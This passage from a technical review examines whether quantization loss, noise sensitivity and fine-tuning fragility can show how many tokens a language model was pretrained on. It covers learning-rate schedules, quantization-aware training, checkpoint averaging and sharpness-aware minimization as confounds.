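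These are correlations, and the team presents its causal explanation as a hypothesis. The team also tested whether the quantization error could instead come from gradients growing towards the end of a warmup-stable-decay run. They trained another model with an optimizer designed to prevent this growth, which reduced it but left the quantization error almost unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues also speculate about curvature, but suggest that it keeps rising as a model trains on more tokens. The two groups therefore mostly agree about what makes a model fragile but disagree about what raises its curvature.

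Curvature measures the overall damage from rounding but does not explain how a network limits it. Chen and colleagues found that rounding changes pretrained and random weights by almost the same proportion. Yet by the last layer of Qwen3-32B, the error in the model's internal state was 5.5 times larger with random weights than with pretrained ones. In the pretrained model, each block of layers tends to add an error in the opposite direction to the one it receives, which cancels part of it. Removing this cancellation in the middle layers almost tripled the relative error in the final state. The cancellation develops during pretraining, so pretraining protects a model against rounding in at least one way, even if long training makes it more fragile in others. Chen and colleagues did not relate the strength of the cancellation to tokens per parameter, so their results do not support either side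 of the dispute.

### Other choices that change the signal

The peak learning rate, like the schedule, affects δ at a fixed N and D. In the 160-million-parameter model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak rate consistently lowered the quantization error. Two versions trained at peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar loss before rounding, but rounding raised the loss less in the one with the higher rate. They saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which they trained on 250 billion tokens at four learning rates and then on another 50 billion while the rate fell. Two models with the same size, training length and loss before rounding could therefore still have different values of δ.

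The shape of the learning-rate schedule does not determine quantization error by itself. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak learning rate gave lower loss and lower quantization error than a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Stronger weight decay also reduced the error, but by less than changing the learning rate did.

Averaging several checkpoints reduces the error too. Each checkpoint contains some random fluctuation from the most recent training batches, and averaging cancels part of it. With the 160-million-parameter model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged five checkpoints taken 500 steps apart. The average did worse than models with a proper cooldown before rounding, but better than all of them after rounding to 3 bits. The largest OLMo 2 models are averages of several final training runs, and each average had lower quantization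 error than any of the runs it combines.

The benefit of averaging checkpoints depends on the number of bits. In *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in which averaging over older checkpoints removes more random fluctuation but discards some of the most recent learning. They trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and averaged ten checkpoints from the end of each run. In the smallest model, weighting all checkpoints equally worked better at 2 bits, while favouring recent ones worked better at 4 bits. In the largest, their best averages beat two schedules with a falling learning rate under both GPTQ and AWQ, by the widest margin at 2 bits.

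Less is known about the choice of optimizer, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues left for later work, but it may become more important. *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) modifies the Muon optimizer to find flatter regions of the loss, partly to reduce the damage from rounding. If developers adopt such methods, a mismatch in optimizer could distort quantization loss as well as weight spectra.

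Training at low precision also makes a model more robust to later rounding, as Kumar and colleagues found in their own runs. SmolLM3's quantization error changed again during its post-training. A few models have unusual quantization errors for no known reason. The 7-billion-parameter Amber's loss spiked briefly during training. The ordinary loss recovered, but the 4-bit quantization error rose sharply. An 8-billion-parameter Apertus model had large, fluctuating errors from the start, possibly because of numerical problems. In both models, the error still rose when the learning rate fell.

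### Reading the signal without the schedule

An examiner who does not know the schedule cannot reliably estimate D from the published law. Two 160-million-parameter models, one trained on 12 billion tokens and the other on 100 billion, had about the same δ after cooldown, so any fixed curve would give them about the same D. That estimate would be wrong by a factor of at least 2.9 for one of them.

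If the true exponent under a warmup-stable-decay schedule is small but not zero, estimating D from δ still fails in practice. With γD = 0.1, a 10 percent error in δ would change the estimate of D by a factor of 2.6, and a 20 percent error by a factor of 6. Going from 10 to 39 tokens per parameter would raise δ by only 15 percent, which a modest difference in peak learning rate might hide. However, both values are below the range of the 160-million-parameter experiment, which began at about 75 tokens per parameter. Quantization error rises quickly early in training, so the signal may be stronger there.

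A high δ is therefore weak evidence of long training, because a low peak learning rate or light weight decay would also raise it. A low δ is also weak evidence of short training, because a developer might have lowered it by averaging checkpoints or training at low precision for ordinary reasons.

The signal is more useful when the developer also declares the recipe. The examiner could then train small reference models with the declared schedule, optimizer and weight decay, and measure how δ depends on D. Training a model with 160 million parameters to 1,900 tokens per parameter takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.04 percent of the compute used to train Llama-3-8B. But the examiner would still have to extrapolate from 160 million parameters to 8 billion. With the published constants, that fiftyfold increase in size would almost double δ at the same number of tokens per parameter, and nobody knows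 how far those constants apply to the new recipe.

Rounding the same model to 2, 3 and 4 bits could show whether the references are suitable. Under the law, the ratio between δ at two bit widths depends only on those widths, so measuring δ at a second width adds no information about D. But averaging affects 2-bit and 4-bit models differently. If the unknown model's ratio is far from that of the references, its recipe probably differs from theirs, and the examiner should not trust the estimate.

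Comparisons within one family of models are probably the safest, because the models usually share a recipe. If two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had both trained on 15 trillion tokens with the same cosine schedule, the law implies that δ would be about 2.1 times as large in the smaller one. If the smaller model had trained on twice as many tokens as declared, the ratio would be about 3. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the two ratios could be much closer, so the examiner would need to know the schedule even within one family.

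## How fine-tuning changes the quantization signal

The quantization law and the dispute over the learning rate both concern models at the end of pretraining, but most models that reach an examiner have had more training. That training can change the quantization loss, δ, as a side effect, or directly if the developer trains the model to withstand rounding.

### Ordinary post-training

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded SmolLM3's weights to 3 bits after each stage of its post-training. Hugging Face trained the model on longer passages, "mid-trained" it on general reasoning, and then put it through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Rounding did noticeably less damage after the long-passage stage and much more after mid-training. The damage then shrank through the supervised and preference stages. The released model averages the weights of the preference-trained model (90%)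 and a mid-training checkpoint (10%), and rounding damaged it less than either one. The team plots these changes without stating their sizes, so only the directions are clear.

They measured damage in two ways. The first, also used in their pretraining results, is δ as a fraction of the original loss. The second is the average drop in accuracy on 12 benchmarks, divided by the share of questions the unrounded model got wrong, so a fall from 60 to 56 percent accuracy counts as 10 percent damage.

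The relative measure can mislead here because post-training can greatly change the original loss. In Altaf's test, instruction tuning raised Qwen3-0.6B's loss on Wikipedia text from 2.90 to 3.91. If δ had stayed the same, that increase alone would have lowered the relative measure by 26 percent. An examiner should therefore compare δ itself.

SmolLM3's post-training moved the signal in both directions, so an examiner can't apply a standard correction for post-training. Under the published law, a stage that raised δ by half would make the estimate of D 2.2 times too high. SmolLM3 is only one model, though, and some of its stages may have been too long to count as light fine-tuning.

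The text on which the examiner measures δ also matters. In *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a task from 41.3 to 66.0 percent. When the fine-tuned model's weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) were both rounded to 4 bits, two standard methods left accuracies of 32.9 and 38.8 percent, below the level before fine-tuning. At 6 bits, the same methods left 57.2 and 63.9 percent. Coarse rounding can therefore remove skills gained from fine-tuning. But the paper doesn't report how the original model's accuracy on the task changes at 4 bits, so these results don't show that fine-tuning made the model more fragile.

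### How many rounded weights a small update changes

How much an ordinary update disturbs the rounding depends on its size relative to the rounding step. In a group of 128 weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the largest weight typically lies about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. Quantization maps that weight to 7, the largest signed 4-bit integer, so the rounding step is about 2.8/7 = 0.4 standard deviations.

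Each weight lies somewhere between two rounding boundaries that are one step apart. If fine-tuning moves it by a distance smaller than the step, the chance that it crosses a boundary is that distance divided by the step. A random update of relative size ρ moves weights by 0.8ρ standard deviations on average, so

share of rounded weights that change ≈ 0.8ρ / 0.4 = 2ρ

At 3 bits the largest integer is 3, the step is about 0.93 standard deviations, and the share is about 0.86ρ.

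| Update | ρ | Rounded weights that change at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Random update | 1% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 20% | 8% |
| Random update | 10% | 20% | 9% |

The figures for the real models assume that their updates are random. Reinforcement learning leaves many stored weights unchanged, so the true share for reinforcement learning is probably lower. The calculation also keeps the quantization step fixed, although fine-tuning shifts it slightly by changing the largest weight in each group. Accounting for this shift would raise the shares by roughly a twentieth.

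Even a 10 percent update leaves four fifths of the rounded weights unchanged. The weights that cross a rounding boundary don't make the model more fragile on average, because their new rounding errors fall in the same range as the old ones. The typical error is the step divided by √12, or about 0.12 standard deviations, both before and after the update.

An update that ignores rounding therefore doesn't change ε in the curvature formula ½ε² tr(H), so a large change in δ on the same text has to come from a change in curvature. If the learning rate affects curvature in fine-tuning as it seems to in pretraining, it could matter more to the examiner than the length of the fine-tune. But nobody seems to have measured curvature across post-training stages.

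### Training with the rounding switched on

Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds the weights before each forward pass, so it trains the model to reduce the loss it has after rounding. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes QAT as a remedy for cases where post-training methods lose too much accuracy, typically at 4 bits and below. It requires longer training and a search for suitable settings.

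QAT has to get around a mathematical obstacle. Moving a weight from 0.0340 to 0.0341 leaves its rounded value at 0.030, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. This is true almost everywhere, and a model with zero gradients can't learn. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding in the backward pass:

∂Q(w)/∂w ≈ 1 if w lies within the range that the format can represent, and 0 otherwise

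Here Q(w) is the rounded weight. The software also keeps an unrounded copy of every weight, often called the latent weight. It computes the gradient at the rounded value, 0.030, and applies the resulting change to the latent value, 0.034. If several updates in a row push the latent weight up to 0.0351, its rounded value jumps to 0.040. Many versions train the rounding step in the same way. Tan and colleagues point out that the estimator gives biased gradients and that the bias is worst at low bit widths, where it can make training unstable.

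Ordinary training reduces the unrounded model's loss and, to some extent, the rounded model's. Quantization-aware training (QAT) reduces the rounded model's loss directly, and its objective doesn't include the unrounded model's loss. QAT can therefore shrink the difference between the two losses, δ, without any change in the number of pretraining tokens, and the examiner would then underestimate D.

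δ can even become negative. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) reports experiments on small image classifiers in which QAT gave a usable unrounded network only if the training used at least 4 bits. A network trained with three-valued weights worked when rounded to those three values and was useless without rounding. A negative δ would be a clear sign of QAT, since the published law can't produce one for any D.

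*Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) found that, in small models, 6-bit quantization-aware training (QAT) left weights no closer to the values the 6-bit format can represent than ordinary training did. The distances were within 4 percent of each other. They were measured before the final decay of the learning rate, so the result might not hold for the finished models. If it does, an examiner couldn't recognize QAT from where the weights lie, and the gain from QAT would have to come from how the network as a whole responds to rounding errors.

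### How many tokens QAT takes

In the largest study of this question, Apple's *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2026), Dremov, Grangier and colleagues pretrained models with 86, 194, 396 and 759 million parameters in the usual way and then continued with QAT at 1, 2, 4 or 6 bits. For each total token budget, they tried several splits between the two phases. The budgets for the smallest model went up to 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 16,000 per parameter, so the data include heavily overtrained models.

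They fitted one formula to 757 QAT runs. It measures training in tokens per parameter-byte,

S = D / (N × B/8)

where B is the number of bits per weight. Twenty tokens per parameter come to 40 tokens per parameter-byte at 4 bits. With S_fp for the ordinary phase and S_qat for the QAT phase, the final loss of the rounded model is

L = 1.598 + 2477/D^0.409 + 57.6/N^0.215
 + 0.430 × 2^(−1.41B)
 + 1091 × 2^(−1.21B) / (N^0.400 × S_qat^0.076)
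 + 139 × 2^(−0.083B) / (N^0.214 × S_fp^0.482 × S_qat^0.190)

The first line has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law for ordinary models. The second line is an error that remains however long QAT runs, the third shrinks as QAT gets longer, and the fourth shrinks with more training of either kind. The formula explains 98 to 99 percent of the variation in loss at each bit width, with a typical error of about 0.02.

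The best share of tokens to spend on QAT grows with the length of training. Dremov and colleagues summarize it with a simpler formula that has one fitted constant:

best QAT share ≈ exp(−6.73 / ln S)

where S now counts all the tokens. Its average error is about 9 percentage points.

| Tokens per parameter | Best share at 6 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 16% | 22% |
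| 39 | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| 1,900 | 42% | 44% | 47% |

For a model like Llama-3-8B, the formula allocates 6.6 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens to 4-bit quantization-aware training (QAT). A QAT token takes almost as much compute as an ordinary one in the paper's benchmarks, so this phase alone would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too much to count as light fine-tuning.

But a smaller share of QAT than the best one can work just as well. When the team checked the formula on a 2.2-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with 49.3 billion tokens, 10 percent and 26.7 percent QAT gave the same perplexity, 11.515. The share mattered much more at 1 bit, where the corresponding increase from 10 to 38.3 percent lowered perplexity from 13.50 to 13.02.

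This model had seen only about 22 tokens per parameter. The law can be used to estimate the effect in an overtrained model, such as the 759-million-parameter model at 669 billion tokens, or about 880 per parameter. At 4 bits, the rounded model's predicted loss exceeds that of a full-precision model with the same token budget by 0.022 if QAT takes 1 percent of the tokens, 0.013 if it takes 10 percent, and 0.011 at the best split. These differences are no larger than the law's typical error, so they show only that returns from more QAT probably diminish quickly.

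This matters to an examiner because the compute needed to train the best possible rounded model is a poor guide to the compute needed to reach a much smaller δ. The experiments don't show how small a QAT phase could be. The smallest QAT shares of training that Dremov and colleagues tried were about 1 percent, and a billion-token fine-tune of Llama-3-8B is 150 times smaller. Their formula also breaks down as QAT approaches zero, because two of its terms become infinite. They compare the rounded model with a separately trained full-precision model, not with its own latent weights, so the formula doesn't give δ directly.

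QAT probably doesn't remove every trace of long training. According to the law, 4-bit QAT can keep perplexity within 0.5 percent of a full-precision model's only up to 84 billion training tokens for a model with 500 million parameters, and up to 2.8 trillion for one with 16 billion. Both limits are about 170 tokens per parameter, and Llama-3-8B was trained on about 11 times that many. At 6 bits, the limit is beyond 100 trillion tokens for both sizes. The figures for the larger model are less certain because it is 21 times the size of the largest model used to fit the law.

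The law can't show whether the remaining gap keeps growing with training, because Dremov and colleagues assumed terms that shrink as D increases. They rejected the form of an earlier QAT law whose penalty, like the one in the Kumar law, grows without limit.

They also found a reason for developers to build QAT into pretraining. In their usual setup, they started QAT after the learning rate had already decayed once. At 4 and 6 bits, they got a lower loss for the same number of tokens in every setting they tried when they started QAT earlier, so that the learning rate decayed only once, during QAT. At 4 bits, the improvement was worth 2 to 14 percent of the token budget. They suggest that rounding destroys much of the fine adjustment made during the first decay. If a developer trains this way, there is no finished model from before QAT for the examiner to ask for.

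### QAT on finished models

Developers also apply QAT to models that have finished pretraining. *EfficientQAT* (2024) does this in two stages. The first trains all the weights and rounding step sizes one block of layers at a time, which needs less time, data and memory than training the whole network at once. The second trains the rounding step sizes across the whole network.

Tan and colleagues tested the result on Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity before rounding was 5.47. Their table compares EfficientQAT with OmniQuant, a post-training method that doesn't retrain the weights. The last two columns show the rise in loss, calculated from the perplexities.

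| Format | OmniQuant perplexity | EfficientQAT perplexity | Rise in loss, OmniQuant | Rise in loss, EfficientQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit weights and activations | 5.87 | 5.60 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2-bit weights only | 37.37 | 33.40 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 14.26 | 76.32 | 0.96 | 2.64 |

At 6 bits, the QAT method cut the rise in loss to a third. If an examiner saw a similar reduction in δ, an estimate of D from the published law would be almost nine times too low. At 2 bits the reduction was only 6 percent. The last row is not a fair test of EfficientQAT, which Tan and colleagues describe as unsuited to that format, but it shows that QAT helps only with the kind of rounding it was designed for.

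*Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar dependence on bit width. At 4 bits, rounding alone reduced accuracy so little that QAT had little to recover. QAT improved accuracy substantially at 3 bits. At 2 bits, rounding destroyed most of the accuracy and QAT restored only a small part of it. However, the paper measured accuracy, which can stay the same while the loss changes.

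The best-known released examples are Google's Gemma models. Google published QAT versions of Gemma 4 in June 2026, according to Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* (2026). They are meant to run on phones, laptops and consumer graphics cards, according to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*. One version targets Q4_0, a popular 4-bit format, and another targets a new format for mobile devices. Google claims that the models in its earlier *Gemma 3 QAT* collection are similar in quality to the 16-bit model and use a third of the memory.

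Google has also published the unrounded weights that these models had after QAT. An examiner needs them because δ compares the rounded model with the unrounded one. It can't be calculated if a developer releases only the 4-bit version. Converting a 4-bit file back to 16 bits wouldn't help, because rounding it again in the same format would change nothing and δ would be zero. The examiner could easily recognize such a file, since each group of weights would contain at most 16 different values.

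### Whether the gain carries over to other kinds of rounding

QAT trains a model for one bit width and one way of rounding. The examiner can choose others, so it matters whether the gain carries over to them. There seems to be no published test of this for large language models. The nearest evidence, from image classifiers, is mixed.

In the *Oscillations* experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with 3-bit QAT scored barely above random guessing when rounded to other bit widths. With three-valued training, both the ResNet and a small vision transformer fell to random guessing at all other widths. *AdaBits* (2019) reports a less extreme pattern for the larger ResNet50. A network trained at 4 bits degraded severely at fewer bits, while one trained at 2 bits kept its performance at more bits but did worse than networks trained at those widths.

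The 2-bit network performed well only after the researchers recalibrated its batch normalization, which stores statistics about typical inputs. Those statistics depend on the bit width. Some of the failures in image networks may therefore come from batch normalization. Modern language models usually lack it, so they might be less affected by a change of bit width.

*Once Quantization-Aware Training* (2020) shows that the choice of rounding step matters too. When the researchers converted a 4-bit network to 3 bits, they doubled the step, so every value in the 3-bit format was close to one in the 4-bit format. The network reached 71.7 percent accuracy at the first epoch of further training and 72.7 percent at the end. An examiner who sets the 3-bit step in the usual way, from the largest weight in each group, gets a step 2.3 times as large as the 4-bit step, and the two sets of values no longer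 line up.

Different causes of a low δ should leave different patterns across bit widths. A flatter loss surface, for example from a high learning rate, reduces the damage from small weight errors, so δ should fall by a similar factor at every width. QAT for a single format might reduce δ mostly at that format's width. Under the published law, δ at 3 bits is about 5.4 times δ at 4 bits. If 4-bit QAT halved δ at 4 bits and left it unchanged at 3, the ratio would be about 11. If language models behaved like the ResNet, δ at 3 bits would rise, and the examiner would overestimate D from the 3-bit measurement and underestimate it from the 4-bit one.

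A normal ratio wouldn't rule out QAT. Some developers want one model that can run at several precisions on different devices, and *Improved Techniques for Quantizing Deep Networks with Adaptive Bit-Widths* (2021) trains networks at up to four widths at once, from 8 bits down to 2. In that paper, networks trained only at 8 and 4 bits lost a great deal of accuracy at 2 bits.

Even less is known about whether the gain carries over between rounding methods. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the jump in δ when the learning rate decays appears under GPTQ, AWQ and LLM.int8(), but their models had not been through QAT. QAT usually trains against rounding to the nearest value, with a particular grouping of weights. Dremov and colleagues used one step size for each row of a matrix, while GPTQ usually uses one for every 128 weights. A model trained for the first grouping may or may not do better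 than usual with the second.

The quantization method also changes δ for models without QAT. *ReQuant* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) starts from a rounded model and repeatedly moves individual weights to nearby allowed values whenever this brings a layer's output closer to the original. Starting from simple rounding, it came close to or beat GPTAQ, a more sophisticated method, in the same format. An examiner therefore has to use the same method, with the same effort, on a model and the references it is compared with.

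The Gemma releases would allow a direct test on language models, with no training needed. Google publishes both an ordinary version of Gemma 4 E4B and the unrounded weights of its QAT version, so an examiner could round both to 2, 3 and 4 bits with several methods and compare the values of δ. The company TheStageAI has already compressed the QAT weights into its own formats. Its *gemma 4 E4B it qat* offers files of 2.72 and 3.27 gigabytes, and describes the larger as keeping more of the original quality. This shows that the weights can be rounded in another way, but not whether QAT made that easier.

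According to Dremov and colleagues, QAT is an important, usually planned part of training for models that run on users' own devices, so evidence of it does not show that a developer wanted to hide anything. Someone other than the developer could also have done it, since Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model with QAT on a phone. Developers most often overtrain small models for phones and laptops, so quantization loss would be most useful for them if the published law held. But these models are also the most likely to have had QAT for ordinary reasons.

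## Sensitivity to noise and further training

A developer can train a model to withstand rounding, so an examiner could instead disturb every model's weights by the same amount in some other way and record how much the loss rises. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied random noise and further training to models with different amounts of pretraining. They were studying whether long pretraining can do harm, not how to estimate compute, but their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether this kind of damage tracks the number of pretraining tokens.

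### Adding noise

Springer and colleagues added a separate random number to each weight:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, Σ is the covariance of the random values the weights had before training, and γ sets the size of the noise. At γ = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the initial weights. Scaling the noise to the initial weights accounts for some layers having larger weights than others, and keeps the noise the same however long the model trains.

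They pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. For the 30-million-parameter model, which they report in most detail, that is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. At a fixed γ, noise raised perplexity on held-out web text more as the number of pretraining tokens grew, which they call progressive sensitivity. Perplexity without noise fell over the same range, so the rise in loss must have grown even faster than the rise in perplexity.

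As with rounding, the examiner has to use this difference rather than the damaged model's perplexity alone, because that perplexity first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. The rise began earlier when the noise was larger.

An examiner may not know how the developer initialized the weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, scaled the noise to the finished weights instead:

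W̃ = W + γ‖W‖_F × Z/‖Z‖_F

where Z is a matrix of random numbers. In this version γ is simply the relative size ρ of a random update, and they used values from 0.009 to 0.025. The choice of scale can change the result a great deal. If training has tripled the norm of a matrix, noise at 2.5 percent of the current norm is 7.5 percent of the initial one. For small noise, the damage grows with the square of its size, so the same γ would do nine times as much damage under the second definition. Weight norms also depend on weight decay, so the second definition brings in another part of the recipe.

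There seems to be no published formula linking noise damage to D, and few measurements on large models. Altaf in effect made one such measurement by applying random updates to Qwen3-0.6B, which raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.60 at ρ of about 13 percent. An examiner can't turn that number into an estimate of D without similar figures for models of known training length.

### Further training as the disturbance

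Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned their small models on ten datasets, including code, school arithmetic and sentiment classification. They used the same learning rate for models with different amounts of pretraining so that the disturbance would be the same size. When they checked this on the 30-million-parameter model, the distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on how long the model had been pretrained.

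At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text more in models pretrained on more tokens. In practice, people tune the learning rate for the new task, which can hide the effect if longer-trained models do best with a smaller rate. Even with a tuned learning rate, web-text perplexity eventually got worse with longer pretraining on four of the datasets.

The best-known result comes from OLMo-1B, for which the Allen Institute published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these checkpoints on 180,000 example conversations. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on instruction following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on science questions. It did only about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion, although the base model had kept improving throughout. Springer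 and colleagues call this reversal catastrophic overtraining, and in OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

The reversal did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 2,500 when the smaller model reversed. If the turning point depended only on this ratio, the larger model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens, but nobody has tested this. An examiner therefore can't read the absence of a reversal in a large model as a sign of short training.

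The result of a fine-tuning probe also depends on how the examiner runs it. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates. Among runs that reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those with higher rates lost more general ability. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared abrupt and gradual switches to instruction data on OLMo-1B checkpoints and concluded that overtraining damage depends partly on how the switch is made.

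The developer's choice of pretraining data matters too. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that had seen some post-training data during pretraining kept more of their earlier abilities after later fine-tuning. An examiner might mistake such a model for one with less pretraining.

Another test measures whether a disturbance changes where further training ends up. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, added a small perturbation to one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then measured the "barrier" between the two trained networks, which is how far the loss rises above a linear interpolation between their losses along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. A large barrier means the copies ended up in different regions of the loss landscape.

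Longer pretraining made the outcome of fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers, but results for language models were mixed. In MultiBERT, an older language model with checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the last checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of five tasks. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo-1B on arithmetic problems. Stability is a poor basis for estimating training length because the direction of the effect can change from one task to another, and each measurement requires at least two fine-tuning runs.

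### Why longer training might make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a network simple enough to solve. It has two layers, with d × d weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and learns to reproduce a target matrix with singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. When its weights start small, it learns these singular values, or "features", roughly one at a time, from largest to smallest.

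Suppose it has learned n of them. Random noise with variance γ² in every weight then raises the expected loss by

2dγ²(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) + d³γ⁴

Learning one more feature of strength σ lowers the loss before noise by σ² but adds 2dγ²σ to the loss caused by noise. The loss after noise therefore changes by σ(2dγ² − σ), so it falls for features stronger than 2dγ² and rises for weaker ones.

For example, suppose the features have strengths 10, 5, 2 and 1, and 2dγ² = 3. Learning the first two lowers the loss after noise by 70 and 10, and learning the last two raises it by 2 each. If the noise variance doubles, so that 2dγ² = 6, learning the second feature also raises the loss. This matches the experiments, where larger noise made the turning point come earlier.

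In this model, fine-tuning similarly changes the strengths of the features the network has already learned and leaves the rest at zero. It can therefore do more harm to a network that has learned more features, provided that the new task needs different strengths from the old one. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays the turning point but worsens performance on the new task.

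The learning rate plays no part in this theory, because the network pretrains in infinitely small steps. Sensitivity grows because of what the network has learned. The theory therefore supports the idea that tokens matter in themselves, but it covers only a linear network. It also suggests a limit for the examiner, since late features are weak and add little to the sum in the formula, which stops growing once the network has learned every feature.

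### Tokens or learning rate

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from a single run whose learning rate fell during training, so the effect of more tokens is confounded with that of a lower learning rate, as it is for quantization loss. Springer and colleagues point this out, and they trained their small models to avoid it. They trained a separate model for each token budget, using the same peak learning rate and a cosine decay to zero. All the models therefore finished at the same learning rate, and the damage still grew with the number of training tokens.

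The models still differ in how long their learning rate was falling. On a cosine schedule this period grows with the run, so the model trained on 128 billion tokens spent 32 times as many tokens in it as the model trained on 4 billion. Watts and colleagues trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and then lowered it over the last part of the run. The shorter that part was, the less the models forgot during fine-tuning, down to 5 percent of training, the shortest they tried. Before any noise, rounding or fine-tuning, loss was lowest at 20 percent. Higher peak learning rates also reduced the damage from all three.

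Watts and colleagues, who include Springer, also saw sensitivity rise with the number of training tokens. But for each token budget they used the peak learning rate that gave the lowest loss, and for the 60-million-parameter models that rate fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. A lower peak rate alone makes a model more fragile, so some of the rise probably comes from the learning rate. The same problem affects their runs with a constant learning rate and a short final decay, in which rounding still did the most damage at high budgets. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues had found no such growth in a 160-million-parameter model trained on that kind of schedule.

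Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining mainly to the falling learning rate, which raises the curvature of the loss and so makes fine-tuning more destructive. Developers usually tune the learning rate for each training budget, and longer runs often get a lower peak learning rate as a result. That would make longer-trained models more fragile on average, but an examiner who used fragility to estimate a single model's training compute could still be badly wrong.

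### Sharpness-aware training

The strongest evidence that the training recipe can matter more than the token count comes from a change of optimizer. In sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), each training step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original weights. The model therefore learns to have low loss both at its weights and in a small region around them. Each step needs two gradient computations, so SAM roughly doubles the training compute.

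Watts and colleagues trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on the same numbers of tokens, using either SAM or the standard AdamW optimizer. For the 60-million-parameter models trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. At the highest token budgets, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM. An examiner who applied the published quantization law, which was calibrated on AdamW models, to the SAM models would underestimate D by a factor of three at 24 billion tokens and by a factor of four to nine at the highest budgets. Random noise also raised the loss less with SAM, and the gap was again largest at the highest budgets.

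This was not simply because SAM trains more slowly. When they compared models with equal loss before fine-tuning, the SAM models still forgot less.

### Whether later training can restore robustness

The closest evidence comes from Watts and colleagues, who took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued training it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. They rounded the weights of both resulting models to 4 bits and measured accuracy on ten benchmarks.

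| Average accuracy | AdamW, before rounding | AdamW, after | SAM, before rounding | SAM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| School arithmetic | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

SAM reportedly cut the accuracy lost to rounding by 40 percent, but most of that gain came from the arithmetic benchmark. On the other nine benchmarks, rounding lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.8 with SAM. SAM also reduced forgetting by 22 to 35 percent after fine-tuning on three datasets, but not on a fourth, which consists of music.

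These figures compare two ways of finishing the run and don't include the checkpoint from before the extra 50 billion tokens, so they don't show that late training made a fragile model robust again. The learning rate fell during that phase, which usually makes a model more fragile, so SAM may only have prevented some of the added fragility. The phase was also too long to count as light fine-tuning. It used 1.25 percent as many tokens as pretraining and about 2.5 percent as much compute, because SAM needs about twice the compute per token. Nobody seems to have tested whether a much shorter phase would have a similar effect.

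Ordinary fine-tuning may also change a model's sensitivity to noise, but the evidence is thin. In Altaf's experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, the instruct version kept somewhat more of its arithmetic accuracy after a random update than the base model did. Instruction tuning might have made the model slightly less sensitive to noise, but this is only one model, and some of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran too long. SmolLM3's sensitivity to rounding both rose and fell during post-training, and its sensitivity to noise may well do the same.

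### How noise differs from rounding

For small disturbances, the quadratic formula ½ε² tr(H) applies to noise as well as to rounding. The two probes therefore mostly measure the same thing, and the loss increase from small noise depends on the learning rate in the same way as quantization loss.

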